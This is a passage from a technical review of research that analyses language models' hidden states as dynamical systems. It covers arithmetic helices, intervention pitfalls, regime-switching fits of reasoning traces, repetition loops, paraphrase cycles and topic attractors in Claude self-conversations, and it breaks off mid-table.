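Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made a similar case for arithmetic. They gave three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. To describe how a model stores a number $a$, they fitted its hidden state as

$$h_a = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

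where the matrix $C$ places these nine quantities in the state space. The period of 2 distinguishes odd numbers from even ones, and the period of 10 follows the last digit. The straight term and the circles together make a generalised helix.

To test the fit, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, $a' + b$, and replaced the state at that number's token with the fitted state for $a$. They then measured how much the score of the answer $a + b$ rose. The table gives the largest increase at any layer of GPT-J for addition and other tasks. The helix, the PCA baseline and the polynomial each used nine dimensions or terms.

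| Task | Full state | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix retained most of the effect of the full state. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. For multiplication and division, the original helix did worse than PCA, which suggests that these tasks use structure in the states that the helix does not capture.

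A model can add two numbers on such circles by adding their angles. For 17 + 25, the angles on the circle of period 10 are 252 and 180 degrees. Subtracting a full turn from their sum leaves 72 degrees, which corresponds to a last digit of 2. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 61.2 and 90 degrees, and their sum of 151.2 degrees corresponds to 42. In GPT-J, a few attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

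Kantamneni and Tegmark could not explain how those layers combine the two helices. Adding angles requires products:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

If $\beta$ is fixed, this is a fixed rotation, which a matrix can perform. That is enough for a boundary head, whose offset is built into its weights. When a model adds two numbers, both angles vary, so it has to multiply them or approximate the product. The researchers did not find where it does so. The helix for the sum explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models', so Llama may also use another method.

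They also tested whether the model could add using positions on a straight line. A line fitted the number states with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J answered over 80 per cent correctly. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that even an almost perfect fit can be too imprecise for addition.

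A circle in the hidden states does not always show how a model calculates. Language models represent months on a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used causal tests on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" with the same base-10 addition it uses for ordinary numbers, rather than by moving around the circle. The errors that Todd and colleagues measured fit this finding. Llama was always right when the month's number plus the offset was at most 12, but it made many mistakes on larger sums, which would be no harder if it were moving around a circle of twelve.

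### What an intervention proves

Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal *relevance* from its causal *role*. A component is relevant if changing it changes behaviour. Its role is the operation it performs, and the same change in behaviour may be consistent with several roles. Deleting the count's subspace shows only that it is relevant, because the result would be similar whether the subspace held the count or only a signal that the text has wrapped lines. Substituting another count is a better test of the subspace's role, because the model's prediction should change when the new count leaves too little space for the next word.

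Even evidence that a component is relevant to a behavior can be misleading. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on zebra finches by Otchy and colleagues (2015), in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' song, but the song recovered after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing deprives downstream circuits of their usual input, which can make them fail even if the silenced region did not perform the lost function. Setting part of a transformer's state to zero carries the same risk, because later layers may receive a state unlike any that occurred in training. Replacing the activity with its average is a gentler intervention, and when Todd and colleagues did this to the count, the effect was very similar to that of setting it to zero.

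Removing a component can also lead researchers to underestimate how much it contributes in normal operation. Hu and colleagues describe research by Rushing and Nanda (2024) on *self-repair*, in which later components partly compensate for a removed attention head. The amount of compensation varies between inputs. If a head adds 3 to an answer's score and later layers make up 2 when it is gone, removing it lowers the score by only 1.

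Copying activity along a chosen direction can fail in another way, which Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose a model has a state $(x_1, x_2)$ in which $x_1$ is 1 or −1 depending on the text but has no influence on the output. The output equals $x_2$, which is 0 for every real text. Copying the component along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ from a text with state $(1, 0)$ into one with state $(-1, 0)$ gives $(0, 1)$, which changes the output from 0 to 1. The output changes only because the copying activates a direction that real texts leave unused, but this creates the illusion that the model uses the information in $x_1$. Copying the whole state would have left the output at 0. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of such an illusion was too broad and would also reject some reasonable explanations.

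Comparing with a full patch is still a useful safeguard. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiment, the fitted helix had a smaller effect than the full state, as a real part of the mechanism should. Gurnee and colleagues chose their six dimensions because the average states of real texts varied along them, not because pushing along them changed the output. In the example above, that procedure would have selected $x_1$, and patching it would correctly have had no effect.

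Gurnee and colleagues also tested their account by changing the text. Some of the counting heads attend to the previous line break in ordinary text, but in records of changes to source code they attend to the string "@@". The researchers inserted that string into the "aluminum" text while keeping the line length the same. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it most were largely code symbols, and the disruption was correlated with how much attention they drew from the counting heads. Code symbols might also make the model less likely to expect wrapped prose, so the correlation does not show that the counting error alone caused the disruption. But the researchers had used their account to predict which heads "@@" would draw away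 from the line break, and the experiment could have shown that prediction to be wrong.

In the line-break study, the researchers knew which number each position on the curve represented, which weights read it, and how the output should change if they altered it. This let them test their explanation, which a plot of a trajectory alone would not allow. The explanation still has gaps, including how Haiku combines the lengths of earlier lines into one width and how it handles words made of several tokens.

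Line breaking and addition are also unusually easy to study because the relevant variables are known numbers. A program can label every token with the correct count, and every sum has one answer. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they began with only decoders and patches, because they were trying to decode quantities that the model did not represent separately. Open-ended reasoning is much harder to study because nobody can label each sentence of a long argument with the value of a known variable, and there may be no small set of variables that describes the argument's progress.

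## Chains of thought modelled as switching regimes

When the steps of an argument have no known labels, some researchers use a statistical model to infer a hidden variable. They record a language model's hidden states while it reasons and fit a switching linear dynamical system to them, hoping that its regimes correspond to phases of reasoning such as planning, calculating and checking. Nair and colleagues fitted the same kind of system to neural activity in the mouse hypothalamus.

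### Three fits and three conclusions

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, collected about 9,800 reasoning traces from eight models, containing about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps. They took the last layer's vector at the end of each sentence and reduced it to 40 principal components, which captured about half of the variance. A single linear rule predicted the next state with an $R^2$ of 0.51. Its errors clustered, so they added hidden regimes, and with four of them the model reached an $R^2$ of 0.68 on new traces. They interpret the regimes as phases such as breaking a problem down, composing an answer, exploring and getting stuck in a loop, but they did not check these names against labelled text.

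In *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, Gupta and Kumar fitted the same kind of model to 997 traces and compared its regimes with labelled phases. The normalised mutual information between them, which is 0 when two sets of labels are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other, never exceeded 0.005. The regimes instead followed the token's position in the trace and its syntactic type.

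*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares four base models with versions trained for reasoning. It reports that this training changes how many regimes a model uses and how it moves between them. Another language model labelled each sentence with a stage of reasoning, and the regimes partly matched the stages. In the smallest reasoning model, one regime contained 78 per cent of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68 per cent of those that checked earlier work.

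| | Carson and Reisizadeh | Gupta and Kumar | Harrasse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Four pairs, base and reasoning-tuned |
| One step | A sentence | Probably a token | A sentence |
| Layer | Last | 16 of 32 | Middle and last |
| Compression | PCA | PCA | An encoder trained on neighbouring sentences |
| Meaning of the regimes | Named by the researchers | Compared with labelled phases | Compared with stages labelled by a language model |

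One of the four pairs includes the model that Gupta and Kumar studied, and both groups used problems from the same mathematics benchmark. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from the choice of method.

### How the method shapes the regimes

The size of a step determines which differences a regime can capture. If each step is a sentence, the current token at the end of a step is nearly always punctuation, so its type hardly varies. If each step is a token, the type changes often and can easily dominate the fit, so Gupta and Kumar's regimes suggest that their steps were tokens. Sentence-sized steps, however, make for short traces. Carson and Reisizadeh's averaged only about four steps each, too few to show whether a regime persists.

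The last layer is also an awkward place to look for phases. Its vector mainly serves to predict the next token, so at a full stop it largely reflects how the next sentence will begin. Harrasse and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring middle layers, but their main comparison between base and reasoning models uses the last layers.

PCA may discard the phases altogether. Gupta and Kumar found no relation between how much variance a direction carried and how well it distinguished phases (a rank correlation of −0.025). Along the second principal component, phase boundaries came with a shift of only 0.29 standard deviations; two bell curves that far apart would overlap by 88 per cent. These results do not establish Gupta and Kumar's conclusion that reasoning is a continuous process, because discrete phases could exist in directions that PCA drops. In the recurrent networks that classified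 reviews, the effect of "not" was in such directions.

Their evidence for position is hard to judge as well. They report a chi-squared statistic of 2,343, but this grows with the number of observations $N$. For a weak association, the mutual information is about $\chi^2/2N$, which would be 0.12 with 10,000 steps and 0.01 with 100,000. The regimes may therefore be only loosely related to position too.

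Harrasse and colleagues avoided PCA by training an encoder to minimise

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_t\cdot z_+/\tau}}{e^{z_t\cdot z_+/\tau}+\sum_{-}e^{z_t\cdot z_-/\tau}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the compressed state of one sentence, $z_+$ that of a neighbouring sentence, and each $z_-$ that of a distant sentence or one from another problem. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. Training pulls neighbours together and pushes the others apart, so the encoder emphasises whatever changes slowly, and regimes fitted to slow variables tend to last. The regimes were markedly less persistent when PCA replaced the encoder.

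As a control, they retrained the encoder with random, non-neighbouring sentences from the same trace as $z_+$. Reasoning models still had more persistent regimes than base models in all 12 comparisons, which rules out neighbouring pairs as the only cause. But the new objective still rewards the encoder for placing a whole trace in one region, which also favours persistence.

They also give a mathematical criterion for when the encoder should predict better than PCA. It compares upper bounds on the two errors, but a lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower error.

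Carson and Reisizadeh's clusters may result from how they filtered and pooled their data. They dropped every step shorter than a threshold to remove what they considered jitter. In one dimension, removing the small steps from a single bell curve leaves two clusters, one positive and one negative. In 40 dimensions, it leaves a hollow shell, so the filter probably doesn't fully explain the clusters. Pooling data from eight models could also produce clusters, because each model has its own typical step size.

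Traces usually begin by setting up the problem and end with an answer, so any regime that tracks position will partly match the labelled stages. A fair test would compare sentences at the same relative position in their traces. It would also compare the 78 per cent with the share of all sentences in that regime, since a regime that covered 70 per cent of the trace would contain most of every stage.

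### What a better fit shows

A switching model can fit better than a single linear rule even when nothing switches. Suppose that the next state $y$ is the square of the present state $x$, so $y = x^2$, and that $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best single line has an $R^2$ of 0. Two lines, one fitted to negative $x$ and one to positive $x$, reach 0.94. A researcher who saw only the fits might infer two regimes, although the process follows one smooth rule.

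In the same example, if we apply the left-hand line to positive $x$ and the right-hand line to negative $x$, $R^2$ drops from 0.94 to about −14. Harrasse and colleagues ran this kind of test on their fitted models, keeping the linear rules but randomly reassigning them to regimes. Prediction became much worse, especially in late layers. They call this a causal intervention, but they changed only the fitted models and did not rerun the language model. The result therefore shows that the fitted rules differ, but doesn't show that the network switches between them.

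Using future information can also inflate a fit. Suppose a state jumps by +1 or −1 at random, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The direction of the next jump is unpredictable, so a forecast's $R^2$ is 0. If the regime label is inferred from the jump itself, the $R^2$ is 0.8. Carson and Reisizadeh's main text bases each prediction on states up to the present, but their appendix infers regimes from the complete trace. It is unclear which version produced the reported score. They also give two scores for the four-regime model, 0.68 in the text and 0.74 in a table. The table has the fairer comparison, with a one-regime model in the same 40 dimensions, which scored 0.58.

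Switching added much less in the traces of Harrasse and colleagues, raising $R^2$ by 0.035 to 0.116 over a single linear rule on two mathematics benchmarks. The gain was larger for the base model than for the reasoning model in all six pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning training creates a richer set of regimes.

Shuffling the sentences within each trace shortened the regimes and turned the gain negative, so the regimes depend on sentence order. But a trace that drifted steadily from question to answer would give the same result. Surrogate data with the same smoothness and drift, but no switches, would be a stricter control.

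### Longer traces, stickier regimes

Harrasse and colleagues found one difference between base and reasoning models in every model family, in a measure they call transition structure. For each regime, it compares the probabilities of the next regime with equal probabilities for all $K$ regimes:

$$\mathrm{TVD}_i = \frac12\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left|T_{ij}-\frac1K\right|$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from regime $i$ to regime $j$. They then average over regimes and read a higher value as more differentiated transitions. However, if a regime stays the same with probability $p$ and no other regime follows it with a probability above $1/K$, the sum reduces to

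$$\mathrm{TVD}_i = p-\frac1K$$

In the next table, $K$ is their effective number of regimes, which discounts rarely used ones.

| Model | K | p | p − 1/K | Reported TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, base | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 4.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B, base | 2.60 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 5.30 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-14B, base | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
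| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 5.80 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 5.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 5.59 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The measure depends almost entirely on persistence and the number of regimes, and very little on which regime follows which. With five regimes and $p = 0.8$, a model that always left a given regime for the same next one and a model that chose the next regime at random would both score 0.6.

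Both ingredients can increase just because a trace is longer, and models trained for reasoning usually write longer traces. A trace that drifts steadily through five equal stretches has four switches, whatever its length. The regime therefore stays the same in 5 of 9 steps (56 per cent) if the trace has 10 sentences, and in 35 of 39 steps (90 per cent) if it has 40.

The selection criterion makes the number of regimes depend on the amount of data. Harrasse and colleagues chose the number of regimes, $K$, that minimises $-2\ell + n\ln N$, where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, $n$ the number of parameters and $N$ the number of observations. Suppose another regime adds 50 parameters and improves the log-likelihood by 0.05 per sentence. The criterion rejects the extra regime with 2,000 sentences but accepts it with 10,000.

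They controlled for correctness by using more than 1,000 school mathematics problems that both models in a pair had solved. With five regimes in every model, the average stretch in one regime was 2.9 sentences in the base version of Qwen-14B and 8.7 in the reasoning version. However, none of their four main controls matches traces for length. When they themselves trained a Llama model on reasoning traces, persistence fell during training.

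### Transplanting the dynamics

Harrasse and colleagues did intervene on a running network. They fitted regimes to a reasoning model and used them to steer its base model. Every 20 tokens, they found the regime nearest to the current state, chose its most likely successor, and pushed the state in the direction implied by the successor's linear rule.

The researchers tested the method on 255 problem cases that the base models had failed in all eight attempts. With steering and eight new attempts, the models solved between 22 and 60 per cent of them, depending on the model and benchmark. The baseline is zero only because the researchers selected cases the models had failed. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail eight times in a row 43 per cent of the time, and even without steering it has a 57 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in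 eight new attempts.

How much improvement to expect without steering depends on the problems. If the base model's chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1 before selection, the expected share solved on a second try is

$$1-\frac{\int_0^1(1-c)^{16}\,dc}{\int_0^1(1-c)^{8}\,dc} = 1-\frac{9}{17}\approx 0.47$$

where $c$ is the chance of success per attempt. Five of the six reported results are below this value. If the base model had no chance at all on most of the selected problems, the expected share would be much lower, and steering might deserve most of the credit. Eight fresh attempts without steering would settle the matter, but Harrasse and colleagues do not report them. They also report no pushes of equal length in random directions, which could help by making the answers more varied.

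The push itself was

$$\Delta h = 8\,\frac{u}{|u|}\,\min(1,\ 0.1\,|h|)$$

where $h$ is the current state and $u$ the direction calculated from the regimes. A state of length 10 receives a push 80 per cent as long as itself, and a state of length 100 one of 8 per cent. Dividing by $|u|$ gives the push its full length even when the fitted model predicts almost no difference between the original and the steered path.

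The choice of target makes the result harder to interpret. Because regimes persist, the most likely next regime is usually the current one. The method would then mostly reinforce the regime nearest to the current state rather than import a sequence of reasoning phases.

The researchers also applied the push at the last layer. If they changed that layer's output, no later attention layer could read the change, so it could affect the rest of the text only through the choice of the next token. One token can still redirect an argument, for example if the model writes "Wait" instead of "So". But to show that the regimes matter, the push would need to work better than an equally strong, unrelated change to the probabilities of every twentieth token.

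Harrasse and colleagues also used the regimes to choose among partly written answers, without steering. They scored four beginnings, continued the best one and generated some new attempts. This beat a majority vote in 11 of 12 settings, and the average gain over all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The regimes may therefore help to predict failure, though that would not show that they are part of the mechanism, and the score combined them with a separate estimate of reasoning quality.

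### A universal constant near the value for unrelated states

Other researchers summarise a trajectory with a few numbers instead of fitting regimes. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, for instance, use an index borrowed from brain research to compare conditions they set themselves, such as ordinary reasoning and forced repetition. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, analysed more than 25,000 traces from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in law, science, code and mathematics. One number was nearly the same everywhere. If $h_t$ is the last layer's vector at token $t$ and $v_t = h_{t+1}-h_t$, the *coherence* of a trace is the average of

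$$\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{|v_t|\,|v_{t+1}|}$$

The measured value was between −0.40 and −0.42 in all eight conditions. Anderson takes 0 as the value for random movement and concludes that transformers reason by zigzagging, perhaps because attention and feed-forward layers pull in opposite directions.

Zero is the right value for a random walk, in which each *step* is independent. If each *state* is independent, as in the 120-degree baseline for word-to-word paths, the value is quite different. Let the states be independent draws with an average squared distance $s^2$ from their mean. The shared middle state enters the two steps with opposite signs, so

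$$\mathbb E\big[(h_1-h_0)\cdot(h_2-h_1)\big] = -s^2, \qquad \mathbb E\,|h_1-h_0|^2 = 2s^2$$

The ratio is −1/2. A sequence with no dynamics at all therefore appears to reverse direction at every step. The table compares several processes.

| Process | Correlation between successive steps |
|---|---|
| Smooth flow, sampled finely | Near 1 |
| Random walk | 0 |
| States that keep a fraction φ of their displacement from the mean | −(1 − φ)/2 |
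| Independent states | −0.5 |

A coherence of −0.40 corresponds to $\varphi = 0.2$, so only a fifth of a displacement carries over to the next token. This is plausible for the last layer, where each vector mainly serves to predict a different next word.

Even that small carry-over is uncertain, because the average cosine depends on dimension. For independent Gaussian states it is −0.33 in one dimension, −0.41 in two and −0.44 in three, and it approaches −0.5 only in many dimensions. If a few directions accounted for most of the variance, independent states could match Anderson's value. Shuffling the tokens of each trace and recalculating the coherence would give the right baseline. Anderson reports no such test, so the data do not rule out independent states.

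The explanation in terms of layers also confuses depth time with generation time. Attention and feed-forward layers alternate in depth time, but Anderson measured the coherence in generation time. The negative value is also not specific to reasoning. It corresponds to an angle of about 114 degrees, within the range that Hosseini and Fedorenko found when GPT2-XL processed ordinary sentences. It is still evidence against describing these token-to-token paths as a smooth flow. A slower, smooth component might exist, and averaging the states over several tokens could reveal it.

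Anderson's headline result about scale needs similar care. In law, the number of principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. Anderson calculated this number from the state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The number was also exactly 501 for both models in mathematics, which suggests that the program computed at most 500 components.

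### Reasoning without words

In *latent chain of thought*, a model feeds a hidden vector back as its next input instead of choosing a token. The last layer is no longer limited to passing a single token back to the first, so the process is closer to an RNN. Feeding back the vector also removes the randomness of sampling tokens during the hidden steps. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods, CODI and COCONUT, in versions of GPT-2-small that take six hidden steps. It describes CODI as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system.

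The main evidence is a quantity they call Lyapunov sensitivity:

$$\lambda(t) = \log\frac{|z_{t+1}-z_t|}{|z_t-z_{t-1}|}$$

This formula measures only whether the steps of a single trajectory get longer, whereas a true Lyapunov exponent measures whether two nearby trajectories separate, so the two values can differ in sign. For example, under the rule $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + 2^t$, the steps soon double each time, so $\lambda$ approaches +0.69, which suggests instability. But the distance between two runs from different starting points halves at every step, so the true exponent is −0.69. Something similar could happen in these models, because each hidden step can also depend on the prompt and all earlier steps.

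Duraipandian and colleagues also fitted a linear rule to each trajectory. Six states give only five transitions, and a linear rule in 768 dimensions can usually reproduce any five transitions exactly, so a good fit is uninformative. They found many negative step-to-step cosines, but they too don't report what cosines independent states would produce.

In their best test of stability, the researchers added noise to the input and ran the model again. At the two lower noise levels, the hidden states moved further on problems the model got wrong than on those it got right. COCONUT's states moved further in relative terms than CODI's, but the researchers attribute this to COCONUT's undisturbed states being smaller. The test supports a link between sensitivity and errors, but not a division into attractors and expanding systems.

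### Resampling a sentence

There is a more direct way to find out what a step of reasoning does, and it needs no state space. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, stopped a trace before a chosen sentence and let the model continue many times. They then compared the final answers of continuations that contained the sentence with those in which the model wrote something of a different meaning. In its simplest form, the effect of sentence $S_i$ on an answer $A$ is

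$$P(A \mid S_1,\dots,S_i) - P(A \mid S_1,\dots,S_{i-1},\,S_i')$$

where $S_i'$ is the alternative sentence. Sentences that made plans or reconsidered earlier steps tended to have the largest effects. The method is expensive. With 100 continuations on each side and an answer that appears about half the time, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed the approach in *Thought Branches*. They argue that a single trace is a poor guide to how a model reasons, because the model could have written many others. They also found that inserting sentences from outside had smaller and less stable effects than selecting sentences the model had written itself.

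A removed idea can return later in the text, much as later layers can compensate for a deleted attention head. Suppose a plan raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent, and the model rewrites the plan three times out of four after it is removed. Removing the sentence then lowers the success rate by only 10 percentage points instead of 40. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. Important planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects.

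These results are stronger evidence than any of the regime studies about what a step changes, because the researchers changed the step and observed the outcome. The results show less about how the change takes effect inside the network. Replacing a sentence changes both the text and the hidden states, so resampling cannot separate a regime from the words that accompany it.

### When a regime would be part of the computation

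A program can recompute all the hidden states of an ordinary chain of thought from its text alone. Any regime inferred from those states is therefore a summary of the text, and whether the model uses that summary to generate the next text is an open question.

A useful regime should at least help predict something that simpler descriptions miss. A regime inferred only from past states should improve predictions of the next sentence in new traces over those of a smooth nonlinear rule that also uses the position in the trace and the content of the last sentence. None of the three studies reports such a comparison.

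The decisive experiment would keep the text fixed and change the regime. Researchers could take sentences where the model calculates and sentences where it checks its work, matched for relative position, and subtract the average state of the first group from that of the second. They would add the resulting vector to the model's state in a middle layer, at every token of a sentence, so that the change could affect later tokens. If the regime matters, the model should start checking its work instead of continuing to calculate. Vectors of equal length in random directions, and vectors that keep the model within one regime, should not have this effect.

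Varying the size of the push would test whether the regimes are discrete. In the frontal cortex of mice, neural activity underlying a choice usually returned to its original end point after a disturbance, and occasionally crossed to the other. If a language model has discrete regimes, it should similarly switch only when the push exceeds some threshold, whereas a continuous process would change gradually as the push grows.

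Researchers need a separate test for persistence, because a model pushed into a new regime may stay there only through the influence of the text it has just generated. To rule this out, they could push the state during one sentence and then make the model process the original text of the following sentences. If its hidden states still stay in the new regime, the network carries the regime internally through the altered vectors of earlier tokens. If they return at once, the model recomputes its regime from the text, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with its character count.

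## Repetition loops, attractors and chaos in generated text

Some patterns in generated text are visible without fitting a statistical model. A language model may repeat one phrase until it reaches its length limit. Two copies of a chatbot may drift towards the same topic each time they talk to each other. A tiny change to a prompt can lead to substantially different text. Researchers have called the first two patterns attractors and the third chaos.

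### The escape law for repetition loops

Farid ran two small, older models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, on 40 prompts at temperature zero. With each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in an exact loop. The median loop was 23 tokens long in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia.

Above temperature zero, a text can leave a loop by chance. Let $\Delta_{iy}$ be the gap between the score of the loop's token at step $i$ and that of a competitor $y$. By the softmax formula, the competitor is $e^{-\Delta_{iy}/T}$ times as likely as the loop's token. The probability $p_i$ of staying at one step, and the probability $r$ of leaving during a cycle of $k$ tokens, are then

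$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_y e^{-\Delta_{iy}/T}}, \qquad r = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i \approx m\,e^{-\Delta/T}$$

The approximation holds at low temperature. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in the cycle, and $m$ is the number of competitors with that gap. The approximation has the same form as the Arrhenius law, which gives the rate of a chemical reaction that has to cross an energy barrier.

The barrier grows as the loop continues. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. Each cycle adds another copy of the phrase to the context, which raises the probability the model assigns to continuing the phrase. The table shows the chance of leaving the loop in one cycle if only one token competes with it, at only one step.

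| Temperature | Cycle 2 (gap 0.36) | Cycle 6 (gap 2.33) | Cycle 20 (gap 3.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.04% | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| 0.8 | 39% | 5% | 1.1% |

Real loops are easier to leave because many unlikely tokens could also be sampled. At a temperature of 0.5, a thousand tokens with a gap of 6 each are together about nine times as likely as one token with a gap of 3.63.

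Farid estimated the gaps from how escape depended on temperature, and the estimates were typically within 6 or 7 per cent of the measured values. Any network that uses softmax would show this agreement, because it follows from the formula. The finding about language models is how the gap changes over time.

If the gap grew by a fixed amount in every cycle, the chances of leaving would shrink so fast that a text could stay in the loop forever at any temperature. In most loops, the gap levelled off instead, at a median of 4.2 in GPT-2. The chance of leaving per cycle then stays constant, so every such loop ends eventually. Setting the probability of surviving $N$ cycles to one half gives the temperature

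$$T_{1/2} \approx \frac{\Delta}{\ln(mN/\ln 2)}$$

With the values that Farid fitted for GPT-2 ($\Delta = 7.0$ and $\ln m = 10.6$, which allow for the many unlikely competitors), this temperature is 0.53 for 10 cycles and 0.39 for 1,000. At a temperature of 0.45, a loop has an even chance of lasting about 100 cycles, so it may outlast any text of ordinary length without being permanent. Loops in larger models took higher temperatures to break. In Pythia models, the temperature for 16 cycles rose from 0.43 at 70 million parameters to 0.64 at 1 billion.

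Farid also tried three ways of getting texts out of loops, which serve as rough perturbation tests.

- Raising the temperature whenever a loop appeared cut exact loops from 68 to 6 per cent of GPT-2's texts at a base temperature of 0.3, but 94 per cent of the texts were still repetitive.
- Deleting the loop and forbidding its first token removed all exact loops at a temperature of 0.5, but 91 per cent of the texts were still repetitive.
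- Adjusting the temperature after every token produced coherent text in 21 to 83 per cent of cases. A fixed temperature of 0.8 achieved 82 per cent.

Farid argues that the trap lies in the context, while the controllers change only the randomness. This explanation fits the first method better than the second, because the second deleted the repeated text. A low temperature may be enough to explain the second result, since even at a fixed temperature of 0.6, fewer than a quarter of GPT-2's texts were coherent.

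Loops therefore meet part of the attractor test. At temperature zero, nearly every prompt led to a loop in every model Farid tried, and GPT-2's hidden states came closer to repeating exactly with each cycle. But different prompts led to different loops, so there are many attractors. The controllers show that disturbed texts often become repetitive again, but they don't show whether the texts return to the same loop. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a loop at temperature zero would test that directly.

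### Paraphrases that alternate

Repetition can also develop over whole texts. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each version tended to resemble the one two rounds earlier. They scored this resemblance as 1 minus the average edit distance between the two versions, with distances scaled from 0 to 1, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and GPT-4o-mini 0.83. For comparison, a single direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, which would give a score of 0.32.

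Comparisons of all pairs of rounds showed that the versions alternated, which the score alone could not establish because a text that stopped changing would also score 1. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, so the shortest possible cycle is two steps. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required a text different from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps. They also found high scores for other tasks, including 0.87 for translating a text back and forth. In that task, however, every second text is in the same language, so the score measures only how well a round trip preserves the wording.

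Paired synonyms are a more likely cause of such short cycles than the finite number of possible texts. In one example, GPT-4o-mini alternated between "safeguard" and "protection". If a model's most common replacements come in such pairs, a sentence of any length will alternate between two versions. Any deterministic rule on a finite set of texts must eventually repeat itself, but its cycles can be much longer. A rule that assigned a random successor to each of a million paraphrases would have cycles of about 600 steps on average.

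This mechanism alone would not produce an attractor. If paraphrasing twice always restored the original, every text would lie on its own cycle and a disturbance would never fade, as in the rotating two-neuron circuit in the first section. However, each text became easier to predict from its neighbours over successive rounds. This is some evidence of attraction, as it suggests that the texts first move towards wordings that models are more likely to produce.

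Wang and colleagues also edited 5 per cent of the text after every round. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, to 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words, and to 0.62 when they swapped words. It is unclear from these drops whether disturbances fade, because two rounds of edits that persisted would change up to about 10 per cent of the text, which is within the range of the observed drops. A single edit followed by several rounds without edits would show whether the text returns to its old cycle.

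The cycles persisted when the researchers switched at random between four models or between four prompts. However, in the main experiments the program always kept the most probable of ten candidates, which favours settling into a cycle, and choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycles. Each cycle largely preserves the meaning of its source text, so texts with different meanings end in different cycles.

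### Conversations between copies of Claude

The best-known use of "attractor" for language models concerns topics rather than wording. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic described 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies of the model. Nautilus quotes Anthropic's finding that 90 to 100 per cent of such conversations turned to consciousness. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the person who ran the experiments describes a common path from philosophy to gratitude and then to what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. The late stages contained short mystical phrases and many emojis. One conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spiral emojis in the whole set, so averages can mislead.

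Some conversations reached the state even when they were not open-ended. In automated tests where Claude had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13 per cent of conversations reached it within 50 turns. This shows that it can be reached from a wide range of starting points.

Later models' conversations with themselves settled on different topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of Anthropic's 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topic in 200 such conversations for each of several models.

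| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
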